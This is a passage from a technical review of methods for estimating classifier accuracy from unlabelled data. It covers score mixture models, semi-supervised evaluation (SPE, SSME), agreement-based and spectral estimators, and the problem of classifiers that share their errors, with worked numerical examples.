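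Joint estimation did worse than separate estimation in all four review categories, which Donmez and colleagues attribute to a violation of conditional independence. The classifiers are all linear models of word use, so they will probably all misclassify a review that praises a film at length before advising against it. Three classifiers with 80% accuracy and independent errors agree on only 52% of inputs. If they share their errors, they agree far more often, and because the model assumes independent errors, it can fit the extra agreement only by overestimating their accuracy. Separate estimation avoids this problem because it doesn't use agreement.

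The paper describes how to allow for shared errors by adding a term to the model for each pair of classifiers, but reports no test of this on the reviews. With two classes and k classifiers, the number of parameters grows from 2k to 2k + 4k², and all of them must be estimated from the same unlabelled outputs. Other researchers have concentrated on the inputs that cause the shared errors. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, criticise the Dawid–Skene model for ignoring differences between items and add a difficulty for each. GLAD, described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, sets the probability of a correct label at 1/(1 + exp(−αβ)), where α is the annotator's ability and β the ease of the item. As β approaches zero, this probability approaches one half for every annotator, so the model can account for items on which they all do badly.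 It still assumes that their mistakes are independent once ability and ease are fixed, whereas the misleading film review would push every classifier towards the same wrong answer.

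## Mixture models of classifier scores, 2011 to 2025

The 2010 likelihood method uses only a classifier's predicted labels, but most classifiers compute a number first and then cut it at a threshold. For two classes, +1 and −1, a linear classifier multiplies each feature x_j of the input by a weight θ_j and adds the products to get a score,

s = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d.

A linear classifier predicts +1 when its score is positive. In *Unsupervised Supervised Learning II*, Balasubramanian, Donmez and Lebanon (2011) estimated risk from the whole distribution of these scores. They took the class prior as known, as Donmez et al. (2010) had, but replaced the assumption of symmetric errors with the assumption that scores within each class are normally distributed, as sums of many terms often are.

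### Fitting two normal curves

Let p be the prior of class +1. The unlabelled scores then have the density

p · N(s; μ₊, σ₊²) + (1 − p) · N(s; μ₋, σ₋²),

where N(s; μ, σ²) is the normal density with mean μ and variance σ². The weights are known, and the two means and two variances are chosen to maximise the sum of the logarithms of this density over all scores. EM works here as it did for the doctors, except that the M-step recomputes means and variances instead of confusion matrices. (Strictly, the likelihood has no maximum, because narrowing one curve around a single score raises it without limit. In practice one keeps the variances away from zero.)

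The fitted curves replace the unknown score distributions in the definition of risk:

R̂ = p ∫ N(s; μ₊, σ₊²) L(+1, s) ds + (1 − p) ∫ N(s; μ₋, σ₋²) L(−1, s) ds.

For the 0/1 loss with the threshold at zero, this becomes

R̂ = p · Φ(−μ₊/σ₊) + (1 − p) · Φ(μ₋/σ₋),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Suppose that 30% of a hospital's patients are ill, and that the fit gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 2.25 for the ill, and a mean of −2 and a variance of 1 for the healthy. The threshold is one standard deviation below the mean of the ill and two above the mean of the healthy. The classifier therefore misses 15.9% of the ill and raises false alarms on 2.3% of the healthy, and its estimated error rate is 0.3 × 0.159 + 0.7 × 0.023, or 6.4%.

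Balasubramanian and colleagues were mainly interested in the losses that linear classifiers minimise in training. These depend on the margin ys, which is positive when the prediction is right and grows with the score's distance from the threshold.

| Loss | Formula | Estimated risk in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0/1 | 1 if ys < 0, otherwise 0 | 0.064 |
| Hinge (support vector machines) | max(0, 1 − ys) | 0.17 |
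| Log (logistic regression) | log(1 + e^(−ys)) | 0.24 |
| Exponential (boosting) | e^(−ys) | 0.36 |

In simulations with independent features, the estimates of log and hinge loss were within about 1% of the values computed with labels once there were 1,000 inputs, and they improved with more. The estimates of exponential loss were much worse, with absolute errors as high as 10, which Balasubramanian and colleagues attribute to outliers. Exponential loss is also very sensitive to the spread of the scores. Its expected value for the ill patients is exp(−μ₊ + σ₊²/2), so doubling the standard deviation of their scores from 1.5 to 3 raises it from 0.69 to 20, while their miss rate only rises from 16% to 31%. The paper prints a different formula, which gives a value too large by a factor of √2 even when the variance is 1. If the experiments used that formula, it caused some of the error.

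### Which curve belongs to which class

Predicted labels from one population are consistent with a whole line of possible class accuracies, but normally distributed scores narrow these to at most two candidates. Henry Teicher proved in 1963 that a mixture of two different normal distributions determines their means, variances and weights, but this doesn't establish which distribution belongs to which class. Balasubramanian and colleagues use the prior, the known share of each class, to decide. In the hospital example, swapping the classes would mean that 70% of patients are ill and that the classifier is wrong 93.6% of the time, which is impossible because 30% are known to be ill. If half the patients were ill, both versions would fit equally well.

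The proof uses only the fact that one class is larger than the other. The scores also determine the exact prior, so in principle it need not be known in advance. Because the model is identifiable, the fitted means and variances converge to the true ones. The risk is a continuous function of these parameters, so its estimate converges too. According to the paper's variance calculations, the estimate is more precise when the classes differ more in size and when their score distributions are further apart.

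All of this depends on normality, which is a much stronger assumption than it looks. (Steinhardt and Liang later avoided it with equations for the moments of three independent views.)

### Are the scores normal?

The classical central limit theorem covers sums of independent, identically distributed terms. Words and pixels are neither, so Balasubramanian and colleagues cite several extensions. Lindeberg's theorem allows terms with different distributions, provided that no term dominates the variance. Berk's theorem allows each term to depend on its neighbours, provided that the range of dependence grows more slowly than the square root of the number of terms. Rinott's theorem represents the dependence between terms as a graph and bounds the distance between the sum's distribution and a normal one. Distant pixels are plausibly nearly independent, and a word's appearance plausibly depends on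 only some of the other words. But a document's subject can affect hundreds of words, and a class that contains several subjects may have a score distribution with several peaks.

Balasubramanian and colleagues accept that whether normal curves fit classifier scores is an empirical question. They plotted scores for news stories from the Reuters collection RCV1 (1,000 word counts), handwritten digits from MNIST (784 pixels) and images of faces (400 pixels). Judged by eye, the curves fit well for random weights and for most trained classifiers. They fit less well for logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which sets many weights to zero and so leaves fewer terms in the sum that gives the score.

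These histograms show only the positive class, such as images of the digit 1. In the experiments, the negative class sometimes combines several categories, such as four news categories, and separate peaks are most likely in these combined classes. An error rate also depends on the tail of the distribution, where a histogram has few cases. A Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, has 0.72% of its mass more than three standard deviations above the mean, against 0.13% for a normal distribution with the same variance. A very accurate classifier could therefore make five times as many mistakes as the normal fit implies.

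Balasubramanian and colleagues recommend comparing the histogram of all the unlabelled scores with the fitted mixture. A bad fit would show that something is wrong, but a good fit is only weak evidence that the model's assumptions hold. Suppose the fit to the hospital's scores is perfect, but a third of the ill have a form of the disease that the classifier cannot detect, and their scores follow the curve around −2. An equal number of healthy patients have old scars and score like the other ill patients. The histogram and the prior are unchanged, but the error rate is 22.7% instead of 6.4%. The scores within each class are no longer normal, and no test on the unlabelled data could detect this.

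### Evaluation and training without labels

The main test on real data used the 20 Newsgroups messages. Balasubramanian and colleagues trained logistic regression to separate two broad topics, such as science and recreation, and tested it on messages from different subgroups of the same topics. In six such tasks the log loss computed with labels was between 0.47 and 0.71, and the unlabelled estimate was off by 0.005 to 0.024, or 1.0% to 4.4%. (The text claims an absolute error below 0.02 and a relative accuracy above 96%, but the task of separating talk from science misses both.)

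The estimates would have been useful. On science against computing, the log loss was 0.709, worse than the 0.693 from giving both classes a probability of 50% for every message. The estimate was within 0.01 of the actual loss, close enough to show this. But the paper doesn't report estimated error rates for these tasks or compare the estimates with the log loss on held-out source messages, so one can't tell how much the mixture improved on the usual practice.

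One can train a classifier without labels by searching for the weights that minimise a label-free estimate of its risk. Balasubramanian and colleagues did this by changing the weights a little, refitting the two curves and keeping changes that lowered the estimated log loss. They prove that the result converges to the best linear classifier if the assumptions hold for all the weights considered. The table compares test error rates on six of their twelve data sets. The last column is for a Gaussian mixture with the known class prior, fitted to the original features instead of the scores.

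| Data | Trained with labels | Trained without labels | Mixture in feature space |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCV1 | 5.0% | 9.2% | 20.8% |
| MNIST, 1 against 2 | 7.0% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 6.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| USPS digits | 3.5% | 5.5% | 10.4% |
| Dexter | 5.6% | 18.7% | 27.2% |
| Madelon | 8.0% | 10.2% | 11.2% |

An error of 9.2% without labels is impressive, although using labels nearly halves it. However, the search favours any direction in which the data form two well-separated groups of the right sizes, and these may not be the classes of interest. The method does worst on Dexter, which has many irrelevant features and needs sparse weights. The Madelon result is hard to believe because the classes are random labels on 32 clusters at the corners of a five-dimensional cube, and a linear classifier can rarely separate such classes with an error as low as 8%.

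When Balasubramanian and colleagues reduced the USPS images from 256 dimensions to fewer than 150, the label-free classifier fell well behind the supervised one, although they suggest elsewhere in the paper that 50 or 100 terms may be enough for approximate normality. On RCV1, a slightly wrong prior did little harm, but a very wrong one made the method useless. In a preprint of the same work, Donmez, Balasubramanian and Lebanon (2010) report that a few outliers raised the labelled log loss more than they raised the estimate, because the estimate comes from a fitted normal curve. The method is therefore likely to undercount rare, extreme mistakes.

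### What a few labels settle

A few labels could have revealed the undetectable form of the disease. Of 20 patients with positive scores, about 19 would be ill if the fitted curves matched the classes, and about 13 in the other case. Welinder, Welling and Perona (2012) based a method on this kind of evidence in *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration*. Their example is a biologist who downloads a program that classifies fruit fly behaviour. Her lighting may differ from that of the laboratory that trained the program, and she is willing to check only a handful of its outputs.

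The log-likelihood in their method, semisupervised performance evaluation (SPE), has one sum for the unlabelled scores and one for the labelled scores:

Σ_unlabelled log[π p₁(s_i) + (1 − π) p₀(s_i)] + Σ_labelled log[π_{y_i} p_{y_i}(s_i)].

Here y is 1 or 0, p₁ and p₀ are the score densities of the two classes, and π is the unknown share of class 1, so π₁ = π and π₀ = 1 − π. The labels show which component belongs to which class, as the known prior did before. Welinder and colleagues use Bayesian inference. They draw many plausible sets of parameters, and for each set they draw the missing labels and compute the performance. The spread of the results gives a confidence interval.

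They also no longer required normal curves. They fitted several families of distributions to 78 sets of scores, each from a single class, and ranked the families by how well they predicted held-out scores. The Gamma distribution ranked in the top three for 53 sets and the truncated normal for 48, and at least one of the two was in the top three for every set. This test is more thorough than the 2011 histograms, but a family can rank in the top three and still fit badly.

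Welinder and colleagues tested SPE on pedestrian detectors and on classifiers of digits and satellite images, with 800 to 2,000 items each. They measured the area between the true and the estimated precision–recall curve, which shows what share of flagged items are correct at each level of detection. With 20 labels, SPE's estimate was almost always much closer to the true curve than an estimate from the labels alone. One pedestrian detector looked perfect on most random samples of 20 labelled items. But for a classifier that recognises the digit 8, the model's densities didn't match the scores, and SPE's estimate was biased.

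Such a bias is hard to remove with labels, because 20 labelled scores have little influence on a likelihood that contains 1,000 or more unlabelled ones. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, tested SPE on five tasks with 20 labels and 1,000 unlabelled inputs. SPE's accuracy estimates were off by 11 to 15 percentage points, compared with 5 to 7 for estimates from the labels alone. On three of the tasks, SPE's error was larger with 50 labels than with 20. However, the test used only truncated normal densities, whereas Welinder and colleagues advise trying several combinations of densities and keeping the one with the highest likelihood.

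Gronsbell and Cai (2017), in *Semi-Supervised Approaches to Efficient Evaluation of Model Prediction Performance*, do without a mixture model. They first estimate from the labelled data how the probability of disease depends on the score, then average over the unlabelled patients. If the model is correct, the large-sample variance is always smaller than with labels alone. The method uses the unlabelled data only to measure how common each score is, so a wrong density cannot distort the estimate as it did in SPE, but it must estimate the relation between score and label entirely from the labelled sample. In the tests by Shanmugam and colleagues, a similar baseline, a logistic regression fitted to 20 labels, did hardly better than the labels alone.

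### Several classifiers and flexible densities

Shanmugam and colleagues' method, semi-supervised model evaluation (SSME), fits one mixture to the scores of several classifiers at once. With two classes and seven classifiers, each input becomes a point in seven dimensions, and each class has its own density over these points.

1. Convert each predicted probability q to log(q/(1 − q)), which can take any value, so that the densities have no hard edges at 0 and 1.
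2. Draw a provisional label for each unlabelled input from the average of the classifiers' probabilities.
3. Build each class's density by placing a small Gaussian bump on every point, weighted by the probability that the point belongs to that class (a kernel density estimate).
4. Recompute those probabilities from the densities and the class shares, keep the true labels fixed, and repeat from step 3.
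5. Draw labels for the unlabelled inputs from the final probabilities 500 times, compute the accuracy or any other measure each time, and average the results.

Shanmugam and colleagues prove an error bound for a simplified version. It has two equally common classes, normal scores, and d classifiers that are conditionally independent. The unlabelled data locate the two normal distributions, and the labels serve only to name them. If c is the distance between the centres, the error in the estimate of c is of the order of

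√(d/(c²n_u)) + c · exp(−n_ℓc²/2),

with n_u unlabelled and n_ℓ labelled inputs, leaving out a correction that disappears as n_u grows. With c = 2 and five labels, the exponential term is already below 0.0001. When the shape of the distributions is known, then, a handful of labels is enough to settle the names, and further precision has to come from unlabelled data.

In the experiments on real data, classifiers predicted three outcomes from emergency-department records (death or intensive care, a return visit, and hospital admission), a molecular property, and whether comments were toxic. The table gives the error in estimating accuracy from 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled inputs. Bayesian calibration uses the labels to adjust each classifier's probabilities, while Dawid–Skene uses only the predicted classes.

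| Task | Labels alone | SPE | Dawid–Skene | Bayesian calibration | SSME, one classifier at a time | SSME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or intensive care | 5.2 | 12.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Return visit | 5.1 | 14.7 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Hospital admission | 7.3 | 14.3 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Molecular property | 6.1 | 11.4 | 4.9 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Toxic comments | 6.0 | 11.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 2.3 |

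SSME's average error is 1.5 points, against 3.4 for Bayesian calibration and 5.9 for labels alone. Over all tasks and four performance measures, SSME reduced error by a factor of 5.1 relative to labels alone, and the next best method reduced it by a factor of 2.4. The abstract gives 2.4 as SSME's advantage over the next best method, but the ratio of 5.1 to 2.4 is about 2.1.

The result for return visits is less impressive than it looks because hardly any patients return. All nine classifiers therefore have an accuracy of 97.7%, and estimating it mostly means estimating how rare returns are. The AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, is more informative. The classifiers' true AUCs are 55% to 60%, where 50% is chance. SSME's estimates are off by 5.9 points on average, about as much as the classifiers' whole advantage over guessing.

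Shanmugam and colleagues present the flexible densities as a way to avoid the assumptions of earlier work, but the estimate still depends on the starting labels, the few true labels and the width of the bumps. This is because, with no restriction on the two densities, one could divide the unlabelled scores between the classes in any way and fit the histogram perfectly. In a test on the toxic comments with 50 labels, the error was 2.2 points with their usual rule for choosing the width and 4.4 to 6.5 points with three alternatives, compared with 4.0 for labels alone. The method can also fail when there are many classes. On a nine-class image task with 20 labels, its error was 8.8 points, compared with 6.6 for labels alone, though replacing the bumps with a neural network reduced it to about 2.7.

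SSME's advantage shrinks quickly as labels accumulate. When estimating accuracy, it reduces the error of using labels alone by a factor of 5.6 with 20 labels, 3.0 with 50 and 1.6 with 100. On the molecular task and on a news-classification task with language models, 100 labels alone give a better estimate than SSME. The labelled inputs must also be a random sample from the population of interest, so a hospital would have to label some of its own scans rather than reuse old labels from another hospital.

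Much of the remaining error is systematic. For the toxic comments, the error fell only from 2.3 points with 20 labels to 2.1 with 100. SSME overestimated the accuracy of six of the seven classifiers, three of them by more than 3 points, and underestimated the accuracy of the seventh, which was trained with a different method. The classifiers' scores have an average correlation of 0.81, so they probably share many of their mistakes. When they all confidently give the same wrong answer, the mistake is detectable only with a true label.

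## Agreement among several classifiers, and whether their errors are independent

The agreement rate of two classifiers, the share of inputs on which they give the same label, is easy to measure without the true labels. If they agree on nearly every input, either both are accurate or both make the same mistakes. If their mistakes are independent, a high agreement rate is strong evidence that both are accurate, and with a third such classifier one can calculate each one's accuracy.

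### Three classifiers and three agreement rates

Take a problem with two classes, and let classifiers A and B have accuracies a and b. They agree when both are right, and also when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong label to give. If an error by A makes an error by B neither more nor less likely, the agreement rate is

g_AB = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b),

which rearranges to

2g_AB − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

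Each factor on the right is 0 for a classifier that guesses and 1 for one that never errs. One equation can't determine two accuracies, but a third classifier C, with accuracy c, brings one new unknown and two new equations. Multiplying the equation for A and B by the one for A and C, and dividing by the one for B and C, leaves only a:

(2a − 1)² = (2g_AB − 1)(2g_AC − 1) / (2g_BC − 1).

Suppose that A and B agree on 74% of inputs, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The values of 2g − 1 are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so (2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, which gives a = 0.9. The same calculation gives b = 0.8 and c = 0.7.

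The calculation does not use the class prior, which Donmez and colleagues relied on for a single classifier. However, as with Hui and Walter's two tests, a mirror-image solution fits equally well, here with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. We can rule it out only by assuming that most of the classifiers beat chance.

The classifiers must also be clearly more accurate than chance. If three binary classifiers each have 55% accuracy and make independent errors, any two of them agree on 50.5% of inputs, half a point more than if they guessed at random. With 1,000 inputs, the standard error of an agreement rate is about 1.6 points, three times that difference.

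### What shared errors do to the estimates

Out of 1,000 inputs, A errs on 100 and B on 200. If their errors are independent, both err on about 20 of the inputs. Suppose instead that both err on 75, perhaps because they were trained on similar data. Their agreement with each other rises from 74% to 85%, while each one's agreement with C stays the same. The formula then gives the following estimates.

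| Classifier | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when A and B share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

A now appears to err on 1.7% of inputs instead of 10%. C's estimated accuracy falls by three points, even though its errors really are independent of the others'. If A and B agreed on more than 87.5% of inputs, A's estimated accuracy would exceed 100% and reveal the problem, but at 85% nothing looks wrong. All three agreement rates are needed to determine the three accuracies, so none is left to check the independence assumption. The share of inputs on which all three classifiers agree adds no information, because with two classes it always equals half of (g_AB + g_AC + g_BC − 1).

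The formula can also fail when the classifiers are conditionally independent, as in Dawid and Skene's model. Suppose that 10% of patients are ill, and that each of three classifiers detects 60% of the ill and never raises a false alarm. Each has an error rate of 4%. Any two classifiers agree on all of the healthy patients and 52% of the ill ones, or 95.2% of patients overall, so the formula gives an error rate of 2.5%. Only ill patients are misclassified, so an error by one classifier raises the chance of an error by another from 4% to 40%. The formula requires errors to be independent across all patients. For two classifiers, conditional independence guarantees this only if at least one has the same error rate on both classes.

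### Choosing the least dependent explanation

In 2014, Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, gave the three-classifier solution and then tried to relax its main assumption. If e_A and e_B are the error rates of A and B, and e_AB is the share of inputs on which both err, then

g_AB = 1 − e_A − e_B + 2e_AB,

whether or not the errors are independent. Similar equations hold for larger groups. With N classifiers there are 2^N − 1 unknown rates, one for each group of one or more, and too few equations to solve for them. Platanios and colleagues count 2^N − N − 1 equations, but with two classes many of these are redundant. Each input splits the classifiers into at most two camps, so agreement provides only 2^(N−1) − 1 independent numbers. For four classifiers that is 7 numbers for 15 unknowns.

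Among all the solutions that match the observed agreement, their method picks the one with the smallest value of

Σ_S (e_S − Π_{i∈S} e_i)²,

where S runs over all groups of two or more classifiers. The expression is zero if all errors are independent. The method also requires every classifier to beat chance, and no group can err together more often than any smaller group within it.

This would not have helped with A, B and C, because the wrong accuracies of 0.98, 0.86 and 0.67 fit the agreement rates with no dependence between errors, and so minimise the expression. A fourth classifier could rule them out, but the method would still return the accuracies that imply the least dependence, and the real errors may be more dependent than that.

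One of the two tests used data from NELL (Never-Ending Language Learning), a system that sorts noun phrases from the web into categories such as river or vegetable. For each of 15 categories, four classifiers labeled about 20,000 phrases. One used spelling (a name ending in "burgh" may be a city), and the other three used the adjectives, verbs and phrases, respectively, that occur with the name. In the other test, classifiers predicted which of two passages from a novel a person was reading during a brain scan. There were 924 examples for each of 11 brain regions. The table gives the estimation error in percentage points.

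| Method | NELL, all phrases | NELL, 50 phrases per category | Brain scans, 4 classifiers | Brain scans, 8 classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least dependence | 0.49 | 0.82 | 10.97 | 4.36 |
| Maximum likelihood | 2.77 | 20.06 | 10.60 | 32.02 |
| Maximum likelihood with a penalty on dependence | 1.54 | 13.11 | 9.61 | 27.95 |

The independent solution with three of the NELL classifiers had an error of 2.82 points, and some of its estimated error rates were below 0 or above 50%. Least dependence did much better and ranked the four classifiers correctly in all 15 categories. Platanios and colleagues suspect that maximum likelihood did badly because the search stopped at local optima. The equation count suggests a more basic reason: many sets of error rates have exactly the same likelihood, so maximizing it cannot identify the true set.

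They averaged |e_AB/(e_A e_B) − 1| over all pairs of classifiers and all categories to show how far NELL's classifiers were from independence. Independent errors would give 0, and the result was 8.18. But the three medical classifiers above have a value of 9 even though they are conditionally independent. The value is 1/p − 1 for any conditionally independent classifiers whose errors all fall in a class with frequency p. Few noun phrases belong to a category such as rivers, so the NELL figure may reflect missed members of rare categories more than shared misreadings.

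### The Bayesian and logical successors

A 2016 paper by Platanios, Dubey and Mitchell with the same main title, *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, replaced the equations with a model close to Dawid and Skene's, but with a single error rate per classifier. A sampling algorithm redraws the unknown labels, error rates and class prior in turn, then averages the draws over many rounds to produce the estimates. The main addition is a prior distribution for the error rates with a mean of 9%, which favours accurate classifiers over their mirror images.

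One extension groups similar tasks, and another groups both similar tasks and similar classifiers, so that members of a group share error rates. Platanios and colleagues present this partly as a way to handle dependence, but classifiers with the same error rate don't necessarily make the same mistakes. If two classifiers in a group each err on 10% of inputs, the model still treats their errors as independent. A reviewer for ICML, which published the paper, thought the grouping seemed "bolted on" and that its benefit might be small, since most of the plots had logarithmic scales.

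*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) added outside knowledge about which categories exclude each other and which contain others. Nothing is both a city and an animal, so if one classifier labels "Phoenix" a city and another labels it an animal, at least one of them is wrong. Every cat is an animal, so a classifier that labels a phrase a cat contradicts one that labels it not an animal.

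The method turns such facts into rules whose terms have truth values between 0 and 1. One rule says that if a phrase is an animal and a classifier calls it a city, the classifier is wrong. If the phrase is an animal to degree 0.8 and the classifier gives "city" a probability of 0.9, the rule is satisfied only if the classifier's error rate is at least 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7. Other rules lower the estimated error rate when the classifier agrees with the inferred label. The algorithm looks for the labels and error rates that minimize the total violation of the rules. This is a convex problem, and solving it took at most ten minutes on a laptop.

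The 2017 paper also compares the earlier methods by the sum of the absolute errors over all classifiers, given here in percentage points. The 15-category task has four classifiers, and the tasks with constraints have six.

| Method | 15 categories, no constraints | 7 categories that exclude each other | 11 categories with both kinds of constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote taken as the truth | 0.47 | 23.8 | 30.3 |
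| Least dependence (2014) | 2.60 | 26.0 | 35.0 |
| Bayesian model (2016) | 0.60 | 23.1 | 29.1 |
| Bayesian model with both groupings | 2.53 | 22.9 | 32.4 |
| Logical rules (2017) | 0.37 | 15.2 | 18.0 |

On the seven categories, the constraints reduce the average error per classifier from about 4 points to 2.5. Without them, a plain majority vote beat every earlier method in the table, including least dependence by a factor of five. This suggests that the first NELL task was easy because the majority was nearly always right, and that the success in 2014 is little evidence of success on harder problems. The reviewer's doubts also look justified, since grouping tasks and classifiers made the Bayesian model worse in two of the three columns.

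Logical constraints can expose an error that all the classifiers for a category share, which agreement cannot. But they expose only errors that make the classifiers' outputs violate a constraint. If every river classifier fails to recognise a river, and no other classifier assigns it to a different category, the outputs violate no exclusion rule.

### Covariance in place of agreement

The agreement formula fails for the three medical classifiers because they agree so often about healthy patients, who are the majority. Covariance corrects for this by measuring how far two classifiers' outputs vary together beyond what their averages imply. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, based a method on it. Write the two labels as +1 and −1, let p be the prior of class +1, and let π_i be the balanced accuracy of classifier i, the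 average of its accuracies on the two classes. If classifiers i and j are conditionally independent, their covariance is

q_ij = 4p(1 − p)(2π_i − 1)(2π_j − 1).

When the classes are equally common and errors are symmetric, the covariance formula reduces to the agreement identity, and the pairwise covariances of A, B and C are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The formula also holds when the classes are not equally common and errors are asymmetric.

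A table of these covariances has a simple structure. Each entry off the diagonal is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column, v_i × v_j, with v_i = 2√(p(1 − p)) · (2π_i − 1). Mathematicians call such a matrix rank one, and the list of v_i is its leading eigenvector, up to scale. Sorting the v_i therefore ranks the classifiers by balanced accuracy. With equal classes, the values for A, B and C are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. If only 10% of inputs belonged to class +1, they would be 0.48, 0.36 and 0.24. The order is the same, but without p one can't tell how good any of the classifiers is. (The diagonal holds each classifier's own variance, which does not fit the pattern, so Parisi and colleagues fill it in from the other entries.)

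In simulations with 100 classifiers, 600 inputs and balanced accuracies between 0.3 and 0.8, the most accurate classifier had the largest entry in the leading eigenvector at least 80% of the time and was among the top five more than 99% of the time. Real data did not always have the rank-one structure. Parisi and colleagues applied 33 learning algorithms to 17 data sets from medicine, finance and other fields. On data sets where independence roughly held, the leading eigenvalue accounted for over 80% of the total. On those with many poor classifiers, it averaged only 51%. On others, including an Enron data set with very sparse features, many classifiers made identical errors.

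Parisi et al. (2014) also studied a cartel, a group of classifiers that follow a target of their own instead of the truth. A cartel adds a second component to the covariances between classifiers. If its target is unrelated to the truth, the leading eigenvector reflects only the stronger of the two groups. A group's strength is the sum of (2π − 1)² over its members, where π is a classifier's accuracy measured against its group's own target. For 67 classifiers that predict the truth with 70% accuracy, this is 67 × 0.16, or 10.7. For 33 cartel members that match their target 90% of the time, it is 33 × 0.64, or 21.1. The method would then rank the cartel's members by how closely they follow their target and put the other classifiers last. The same failure can occur without collusion if a third of the classifiers share a flaw.

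### Recovering class accuracies and the prior

Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, went from rankings to actual accuracies. Let μ be the average output of a classifier and v its entry in the eigenvector, now scaled so that the products v_i v_j equal the covariances. If the prior p is known, then

sensitivity = ½ [1 + μ + v√((1 − p)/p)],

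specificity = ½ [1 − μ + v√(p/(1 − p))].

The formulas give the correct sensitivity and specificity for the three medical classifiers, for which the agreement formula gave the wrong error rate. Each classifier flags 6% of patients, so μ = −0.88. Each pair has a covariance of 0.1296, so v = 0.36. With p = 0.1, the sensitivity is ½(1 − 0.88 + 1.08) = 0.6 and the specificity is ½(1 + 0.88 + 0.12) = 1.

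The prior itself comes from a third moment, the average product of three classifiers' deviations from their means. If the classifiers are conditionally independent in triples, this moment divided by v_i v_j v_k is

(1 − 2p) / √(p(1 − p)).

In the example, the moment is 0.1244 and v³ is 0.0467, so their ratio is 2.67, which corresponds to p = 0.1. The three averages, three covariances and one third moment give seven numbers for seven unknowns, as with the three radiologists. The model is also essentially the same, but the solution no longer depends on where the EM algorithm starts.

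Jaffe and colleagues also propose trying each possible prior, computing the sensitivities and specificities it implies, and keeping the prior that makes the predictions most probable. In simulations this was more accurate than the third-moment method. Both methods converge to the true prior if the independence assumptions hold. On real data, Jaffe and colleagues mainly measure how well the classifiers do in a vote weighted using the estimates. With ten classifiers separating gamma rays from background on 19,000 inputs, this vote scored about two points higher than one using the weights of Parisi and colleagues. This is only indirect evidence that the estimates are accurate, since rough weights can produce a good vote. With more than two classes, the method estimates each classifier's accuracy on each class, but means and covariances are not enough to determine which wrong labels the classifier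 gives.

### Detecting groups that share errors

With four classifiers, the covariances can reveal shared errors. If all four are conditionally independent, the products q_AB q_CD, q_AC q_BD and q_AD q_BC are equal, because each equals v_A v_B v_C v_D. For example, if a classifier D with 80% accuracy is added to A, B and C, again with equal classes, all three products are 0.115. If A and B share errors as before, q_AB rises from 0.48 to 0.70 and the first product rises to 0.168, while the other two do not change. The unequal products show that the four classifiers are not conditionally independent, but not whether A and B or C and D share errors. A fifth independent classifier would show which pair does.

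*Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) builds a test on such comparisons. For each pair of classifiers i and j, the test adds up |q_ij q_kl − q_il q_kj| over all other pairs k and l. A high total suggests that i and j share errors, and a clustering algorithm uses these totals to sort the classifiers into groups. The model assumes that each group has an unobserved source of labels, which is itself sometimes wrong. The classifiers in a group reproduce their source's labels with independent errors, and the sources err independently given the true label. The methods for independent classifiers can therefore estimate each classifier's accuracy relative to its source, and then each source's accuracy relative to the truth.

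They tried this on the DREAM challenge, a competition to detect cancer mutations in DNA. One data set has predictions from 124 programs by different laboratories. Covariances computed with the true labels showed groups of strongly dependent programs, and the totals computed without labels identified mostly the same pairs. The table gives the balanced error, in percent, of several ways to combine all the programs.

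| Data set | Best single program | Majority vote | Independent model | Independent model with true accuracies | Model with groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| S2 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| S3 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

Giving the independent model the true accuracies made no difference, so its remaining disadvantage comes from treating related programs as independent. These results are again for the combined prediction and don't show how far off the accuracy estimates for the individual programs were. In simulations with 20 classifiers, the method did nearly as well as the best possible rule when up to six of them formed a dependent group, but did worse with larger groups. Afshar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking and Combining Latent Structured Predictive Scores without Labeled Data*, pursue the same aim for classifiers that output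 continuous scores.

A more serious limit is that the test needs classifiers outside the group for comparison. If all the classifiers copy one teacher, the covariances are rank one again and the test detects no dependence. Suppose the classes are equally common, the teacher is right 80% of the time and each classifier copies it 90% of the time, with all errors symmetric. Each classifier is then right on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, of inputs. Every method in this section would estimate its accuracy at 90%, because the teacher's labels fit the data exactly as well as true labels would.

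### Are errors independent in practice?

Separate training does not guarantee independence. In another experiment, Jaffe and colleagues trained 16 classifiers of four common types, each on its own random sample, and still found strong dependence. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, found that large ImageNet classifiers also agree with one another much more than their accuracies imply.

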